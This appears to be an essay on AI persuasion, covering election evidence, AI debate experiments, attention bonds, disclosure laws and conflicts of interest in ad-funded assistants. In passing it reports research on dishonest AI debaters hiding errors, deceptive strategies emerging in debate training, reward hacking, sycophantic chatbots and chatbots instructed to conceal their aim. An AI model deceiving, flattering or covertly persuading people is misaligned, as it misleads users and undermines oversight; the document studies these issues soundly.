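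Simple advice helped receivers check claims more efficiently. Mahmud and colleagues told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and how much they had spent on checks in total. In games with 24 facts, Grok then spent about 19% less on checking and its overall score rose by about 6%, without further training.

### Where are the effects outside the laboratory?

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading her. The participants in these experiments were paid to read what the AI wrote. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls such studies "easy-mode persuasion", because people who volunteer for a long conversation probably don't hold their views very strongly and tend to trust the AI by default.

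Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the at least $187 million that campaigns spent on AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. He adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations gained a real audience.

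Companies that sell AI texting report higher response rates. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) quotes a partner at Vector Political, one such firm, as saying that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But the firm told CBS News that its 3 million texts had led to about 35,000 conversations, or just over one per hundred texts.

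With so few replies, even a strong persuader would have a small effect on an election. Suppose 1.7% of voters reply, all of them have a full conversation, and one in 25 of them then switches to the chatbot's candidate, the rate in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. The campaign would gain 68 votes for every 100,000 people it texts. The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign saves by using AI. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

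The same arithmetic weakens Tadepalli's polling evidence. An effect of 68 votes in 100,000 would be far too small to notice next to a polling error of four points. Most of the spending he describes also went on advertisements, whereas the experiments tested conversations. The midterms show that AI didn't visibly transform campaigning, but we can learn little from them about how a conversation with an AI affects the people who have one.

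Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of the argument about attention, noting that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness and that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid study. They also answer some doubts about their participants. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 groups they examined, and it is hard to explain an effect still detectable months later as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

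Their other reply is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An assistant already has its user's attention, whereas a campaign has to interrupt voters to get it. A sales agent also has the householder's attention when the householder has come to ask for a price. In those settings, the experimental results may be a better guide than the midterms. Whoever decides what a popular assistant argues for could then have more influence than any campaign that sends texts.

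The experiments are a poorer guide to contests in which both sides have an AI. Participants heard from one persuader at a time, but voters and buyers can often hear a rival's answer before deciding. That answer could cancel much of the first persuader's effect.

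## Do people judge better after hearing two opposing AIs?

AI safety researchers have tested what happens when people hear two opposing AIs, but their aim was to learn how a person could check the work of an AI that knows more than the person does. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

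Experimenters usually compare debate with a single AI adviser. The adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one AI's answer is in a similar position to the judge.

People judged no better after hearing two early AI debaters than after hearing one AI adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between humans and 74% after hearing one human adviser. With AIs in those roles, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one adviser, partly because the AIs argued so badly for wrong answers.

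Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and found a clear benefit from debate. Their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after one adviser and 60% with no help. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story to support it.

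### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In another 448, a single copy argued for an assigned side.

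*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic air travel. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Each person in the debate group read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often people in the two studies were right before and after.

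| Judges | Two debaters | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, everyone | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven points. The single adviser did the most harm to people with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 23% of sessions with an adviser and 9% of debates. For the sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance.

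People followed the adviser closely, which its overall result of 60% does not show. Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures imply that judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the adviser was right, but in only 37% of those where it was wrong. Judges agreed with the adviser's side in half of the sessions at the start and in 73% at the end. When the adviser argued against judges who had the right answer, they gave it up about half the time.

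At those rates, people would judge more accurately with a single adviser than they did after a debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. A loyal AI that knows its subject may well be that reliable. A seller's agent recommends the battery regardless of the facts, so it is right only as often as the battery suits the household. People might also follow an adviser more or less closely if they knew how often it had been right.

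The science and technology result is less certain than it looks. The debate group started well below 50%, so part of its 16-point gain may be a return toward the average. It finished nine points ahead of the adviser group, but the groups had only about 90 and 80 members, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The result still agrees with the COVID-19 study, which had many more sessions.

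### Evidence from both sides, or rebuttal?

A debate gives the judge evidence for both answers and lets each side attack the other's argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these effects, using an AI as the judge. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one adviser. When the researchers combined its verdicts on two separate advisers, one for each answer, accuracy rose to 72%, although neither adviser had replied to the other. They conclude that a sizeable part of debate's advantage comes from the judge seeing evidence for both sides. A filter AI that found the case against a battery could therefore help the householder without arguing with the seller.

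Rebuttal matters more when the judge is weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI proposed an answer to a mathematics problem, a second criticised it, and the first could then reply. Training with a weakened AI judge that saw this reply gave nearly the same accuracy as training with a stronger judge that did not. By contrast, Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

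The householder might also ask her filter AI to read both sides and decide for her. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges imitating people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than the human judges. In the science and technology study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after the debates, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already.

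### Sounding persuasive and arguing well

Readers may be impressed by qualities that have little to do with whether an argument holds up. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates about British politics among 13 students and nine AI systems. Their platform, PERSUASIO, applies a formal theory of argument. It records each speaker's claims, and a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The researchers also asked 3,234 people to compare short excerpts and say which speaker was more persuasive.

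These readers ranked all nine AI systems above every student. Under the formal rules, a student came first and five students were in the top ten, including the one readers had found least persuasive.

However, each AI decided for itself whether it had conceded, so a low formal rank may only mean that a model concedes too readily. The study suggests that sounding persuasive and defending a position are different skills, but the researchers ran no significance tests. Because the political question had no correct answer, the study also doesn't show that readers came to believe anything false.

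*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested AI judges on questions with known answers. One AI explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, and another defended a false answer with complete confidence. Neither could reply to the other before a third AI chose between them. The third AI sometimes chose the false answer and reported high confidence. For most models, these confident mistakes were least common when the answers were 90 to 120 words long.

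This resembles a filter AI adding a sober note to an enthusiastic sales pitch. But all the judges were small open-weight models, and each judged arguments written by copies of itself, so people might respond quite differently.

The honest side may have a natural advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their positions on 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated in front of an AI judge, and all four won more often when they defended the position they had given earlier. But when another AI compared individual arguments with the authorship hidden, it rated the ones that went against the writer's own position as clearer and more relevant.

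If models mostly believe what is true, this helps the side with the facts. But Carro and colleagues point out that a debater who sincerely believes a false claim could argue as well as its opponent. A battery company could perhaps create such a debater by training its agent only on favourable material.

### Training debaters to win

Debate might fail if developers train AIs to win at any cost, but the evidence on this is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that judges were right more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when a single adviser was more persuasive. Good debaters also gained more than poor ones from arguing for the right answer.

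In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating strategies over 20 generations by keeping those that won most often and having an AI write variations on them. Strategies that won more often generally also led an AI judge to more correct answers. But in one run, deceptive strategies overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations.

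Both studies measured the judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the same debater, so the honest and dishonest sides had the same tricks available. When opposing principals pay for their own AIs, the AIs may not be so evenly matched.

### What if one debater is better?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged questions with known answers after debates between deliberately unequal AIs. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between unequal debaters, but only to rank them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies how contests between an overseer and the AI it supervises change as the gap in their skill grows.

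The 2025 debates on moral questions come closest to measuring how often a skilled debater can persuade people of a false answer. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates against the other three models. Each model argued both sides of every question, so o3's success came from skill rather than from having the easier side. The debates don't measure persuasion toward false answers directly, because the judge was an AI and the questions had no agreed answers.

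The rating formula that Khan and colleagues used gives a rough idea of how a gap in skill affects the result. It treats a debater's skill and the advantage of being right as multipliers on the odds of winning. Suppose that between equally skilled debaters, the one that is right wins with odds of 3 to 1. The judge is then right 75% of the time, close to the 76% that Khan and colleagues found with AI judges. Now suppose one debater is skilled enough to win 70% of debates when neither side has the better case, or odds of 7 to 3. If this debater is right, its odds of winning are 3 × (7/3), or 7 to 1. If it is wrong, its opponent's odds are 3 ÷ (7/3), or 9 to 7.

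The next table assumes that the stronger debater is right half the time, so the tilt is her share of wins above 50%.

| Stronger debater's win rate when neither has the better case | Judge is right when she is right | Judge is right when she is wrong | Judge's overall accuracy | Tilt toward her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| 70% | 88% | 56% | 72% | 16 points |
| 90% | 96% | 25% | 61% | 36 points |

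As in the ratio model of spending, a moderate advantage barely affects accuracy but shifts many verdicts toward the stronger side. The table is based on the assumption that being right helps every debater equally. Khan and colleagues found that it helps better debaters more, so the actual effect may be smaller.

Robinson and colleagues tested each of their three models in a plain version and in an elaborate one, with several AI agents planning each reply and a database of political arguments to draw on. For all three models, readers ranked the elaborate version higher than the plain one, but it ranked lower under the formal rules. The samples are small, but the results raise the possibility that extra computation makes a case look stronger without making it easier to defend.

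A more capable debater can also make its errors hard to find. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult ones. Its opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. The paper proposes a form of debate in which an honest opponent can still win against any incorrect argument. Other theoretical results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, including *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which leaves the case of limited debaters as an open problem.

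### What real contests lack

Most of these experiments protect the weaker side in ways that a market or an election doesn't. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per argument, and the limit in the science and technology study was 100. A battery company can send the householder as many words as she will read. These limits could matter a great deal, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost its lead over expert human persuaders when it had to write at roughly their length and speed.

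Speaking order also matters. When Carro and colleagues had AI debaters take turns instead of writing simultaneously, their AI judge usually favoured whoever spoke second and so had the last word. A well-funded seller can reply to every objection and make sure the buyer reads his message last.

Debaters in an experiment also have to answer the same question, whereas real rivals can choose their own subjects. A battery maker can talk about savings while a consumer group talks about fires. In the science and technology study, the researchers instructed each debater to keep its position consistent, because two copies of a truthful model might otherwise have moved toward the same position.

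Finally, the experimenters paid their judges to hear both sides, but a householder can buy as soon as the first agent has finished. If the COVID-19 results carried over to a seller whose claim is false, 37% of householders who heard only the seller's agent would decide correctly, compared with 70% of those who also heard a rival. If only one householder in four stayed for the rival's answer, about 46% of all householders would decide correctly.

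## Which rules and designs would favour the receiver?

A householder gets none of the protections that experimenters give their judges unless the law or the design of her AI provides them.

### A deposit for her attention

A tax on messages would make the receiver's inbox less crowded, but useful senders would pay as much as useless ones. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) instead proposes a refundable deposit, called an attention bond.

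1. The householder announces how much a stranger must deposit to write to her.
2. A sender puts down the deposit with his message. Her mail system deletes messages that come without one.
3. She reads the message and either keeps the deposit or returns it.
4. If she wants to hear from him again, she lets him write without a deposit.

The bond makes the sender screen his own messages, since he knows what they contain before the receiver does. A spammer, unlike an old friend, doesn't expect to get his money back.

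The bond can serve the receiver better than a perfect filter. Suppose reading a message would waste 10 cents' worth of her time but earn the sender $2. A perfect filter would block the message. If the sender instead posts a 50-cent bond and the receiver reads the message and keeps the bond, she gains 40 cents and the sender gains $1.50.

She can also charge some senders more than others by keeping their deposits more often. If sending costs nothing and a sender's possible gains are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, her best average charge is

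½ × (his largest possible gain − the average value of his messages to her)

where the value to her allows for her reading time.

| Sender | Largest gain per message | Average value to her | Her best average charge | Messages still worth sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of sound batteries | $5 | $1 | $2 | 60% |
| Maker of poor batteries | $5 | −$1 | $3 | 40% |
| Richer maker of poor batteries | $15 | −$1 | $8 | 47% |

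When the two makers have the same amount to gain, the bond discourages the poor one more. But if the sound maker could gain $9 and the poor maker $5, the receiver would charge the sound maker $4, which is more than she would charge the poor one. Loder and colleagues show that she charges the better sender less only if the difference in the senders' value to her exceeds the difference in what they stand to gain.

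The main objection is that rich senders can afford to lose their deposits. A company that expects to make $1,000 by selling someone a useless battery won't mind losing $8. In BU Today's *How to Kill Spam Dead in Its Tracks*, Van Alstyne himself criticised plans by Yahoo and AOL to charge bulk mailers for direct access to inboxes. He expected such fees to reduce fraud but increase advertising by companies that could pay.

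A bond burdens a poor but useful sender less than a fee does. A consumer group, for example, needs the cash for the deposit but gets it back if the receiver values the message. The receiver can also set a negative bond, which means paying for messages that she wants but that nobody gains much by sending, such as an independent tester's report.

However, all this depends on her recognising a useful message once she has read it. She may return a persuasive seller's deposit and discover a year later that the battery saves her nothing. Her filter AI could instead hold the deposit until her electricity bills show the promised saving. The deposit would then guarantee the seller's claim, so it would have to be much larger than one that only pays for her time.

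Fraud is another problem. A post on the blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* predicts that people would hate the system because it would attract constant scams. Loder and colleagues concede that recipients could fake interest to collect deposits. With AI, one person could pretend to be thousands of interested households, so the system would need a reliable way to check identities.

### What does an AI label tell people?

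Disclosure laws require persuaders to reveal something about themselves. The table lists the main European rules on AI persuasion, with three examples from American states.

| Law | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Bans AI that uses manipulation or deception, or exploits people's age, disability or poverty, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm |
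| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. Publishers must label some AI-written text |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Bans passing off a bot as human to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Businesses must tell customers who might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person |
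| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | Operators must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human |

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the chatbot rule doesn't apply when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. The law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2026), puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Formal enforcement of the older ban in Article 5 also began in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Makers of systems already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output, but the chatbot rule had no grace period, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

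In Europe, a battery company's sales chatbot therefore has to identify itself as an AI, but the company probably doesn't have to disclose that its sales letters are AI-written. The rule on text covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Article 50* also exempts text that a human has reviewed, if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither rule requires the company to reveal its instructions to the chatbot.

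Labels that only identify a message as AI-written seem to have almost no effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy, written by GPT-4o. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by about 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Some earlier studies, surveyed in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), found that people rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but an argument can still change people's minds even if they rate it as unpersuasive.

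In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a fuller disclosure on 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw an AI label, and another saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's side, in points out of 100 |
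|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

At least 98% of people in every group knew afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, even without a label. The label therefore gave them no new information, but the instructions did.

Knowing about an AI's bias doesn't always protect people, though. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. People warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less than people who saw no warning, but they were about as sure they were right and no more willing to apologise. The warning described a general tendency, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people exactly what the chatbot in their study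 was trying to do. People may also find it harder to discount flattery than an argument about policy.

Revealing a persuader's aim could also weaken honest persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used policy questions without correct answers, so they couldn't test whether people who changed their views less judged better. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it, which gives even an honest campaign a reason to avoid full disclosure. A dishonest campaign can misstate its aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

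Knowing a persuader's sponsor could help the receiver's filter AI judge whether the persuader is honest, because the AI could look up how the sponsor's earlier claims turned out. An EU regulation already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't cover chatbots.

The householder talking to a battery company's agent already knows that it wants a sale. Disclosure would tell her more if the persuasion came from an adviser she thought was on her side.

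### Whom does the assistant work for?

*AI loyalty* (2020) argues that assistants should put their users first, as doctors and lawyers must. It suggests that an AI could be more loyal than a doctor because it has no salary or pride of its own. But the company that runs the AI needs revenue, some of which now comes from advertisers.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. They appear in a labelled section beneath the answer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*, and subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans don't see them. The company says advertising doesn't influence the answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction for ad space. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for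 the good of humanity* reports that OpenAI also draws on users' wider use of the product unless they turn personalisation off.

By November, companies in 44 more countries could buy advertisements in ChatGPT through a sales partner, according to Monitorul de Galati's *ChatGPT introduce reclame în 44 de țări*. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as personal health, but Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to its rules between March and August.

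OpenAI also offers "dots", an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked and can buy things for its user. In December, the company told Digiday that it was concentrating on the assistant itself before considering advertisements in it. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* interprets this as leaving the possibility open. An advertisement beneath an answer is easy to ignore. But if an assistant chose the battery itself and the assistant's maker earned a commission on each sale, the maker would be in the prosecutor's position and could profit from recommending batteries to households that wouldn't save money.

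Fiduciary duties are a possible remedy. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally required to act in another person's interests. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies owe duties of this kind to people who come to rely on their assistants over weeks or months. The duty of loyalty forbids a company from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. A trustee who invests a trust's money in a business that she profits from breaks this duty even if the investment does well. Similarly, proving a breach would require showing only that the company had let a conflicting interest shape its assistant's advice about a battery, not that the advice was bad.

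Lange takes three steps for handling conflicts of interest from fiduciary law. A company must remove the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must stop the conflict from affecting its judgment, for example by separating the team that earns the revenue from the team that trains the assistant. If that fails, it must give up the activity. A commission on battery sales would fall under the first step, because the company could easily remove it. Advertisements beside the answers would call for the second step, and an auditor could check the separation by asking the assistant the same questions before and after a battery maker starts to advertise.

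Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised a broader proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. In Lange's summary, they object that the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, that regulators would struggle to enforce the duty at such a scale, and that the reassuring label "fiduciary" might discourage stronger measures. Lange replies by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods and by treating it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This answers the objection about stronger measures better than the one about the conflict of interest, because a company that depends on advertising may be unable to complete even the second step.

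Specific rules would make the duty easier to enforce. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends combining a general duty of loyalty with clearer rules for particular situations. A ban on sales commissions could be one such rule. The rules would have to bind the company as well as the software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that self-interest is the usual problem with human agents, but that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited.

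The case is harder when one company supplies both the seller's agent and the householder's filter. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. The supplier could be loyal to both if it kept their data apart and gave them equally capable models, but the seller probably pays it far more than the householder does. It might also let the seller test sales pitches on a copy of her filter. A rule could forbid such tests and require the supplier to tell her that it also works for the seller.

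### Good filters for everyone

ChatGPT users have to pay to avoid advertisements. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. If assistants with fewer conflicts of interest cost more, poorer households will have less protection from persuader AIs.

A government could help households pay for a filter of their choice, or run one itself, perhaps alongside a shared investigator AI. The filter might not need to be as capable as the best commercial persuaders. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, a guard weaker than the persuader did almost as well as an equally capable one.

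Filters can also pool information, as spam filters do, and *AI loyalty* suggests that loyal assistants could help people with common interests in the same way. But Loder and colleagues warn that block lists are generally ineffective when senders can easily change names. A shared list would work better if unknown sellers had to put down a deposit or prove their identity.

A filter that everyone uses can become a means of censorship. In December 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that lists web pages with images of child abuse, listed a Wikipedia article about a 1976 rock album because of the album's cover. Most large British internet providers used the list, so many readers lost access to the article until the foundation reversed its decision four days later. The foundation meant only to protect children, but a government that ran the main filter might also be tempted to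 block its critics.

Competition between filters reduces this danger only if the filters make different mistakes. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 5% of honest new battery makers. If every household uses the same filter, those makers lose all their customers. If households are divided equally among five filters that err independently, an honest new maker has about a 0.1% chance of losing most of its customers. But if all five rely on the same block list, the risk goes back to 5%. Filters would therefore do better to share evidence, such as complaints and measured savings, but reach their own verdicts.

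A filter that enforces a high standard of evidence protects the householder only if she can't see what it has deleted, so someone else would have to check it for censorship. An independent auditor could examine the deleted messages for her, and a seller who thought the filter had treated him unfairly could appeal to the auditor.
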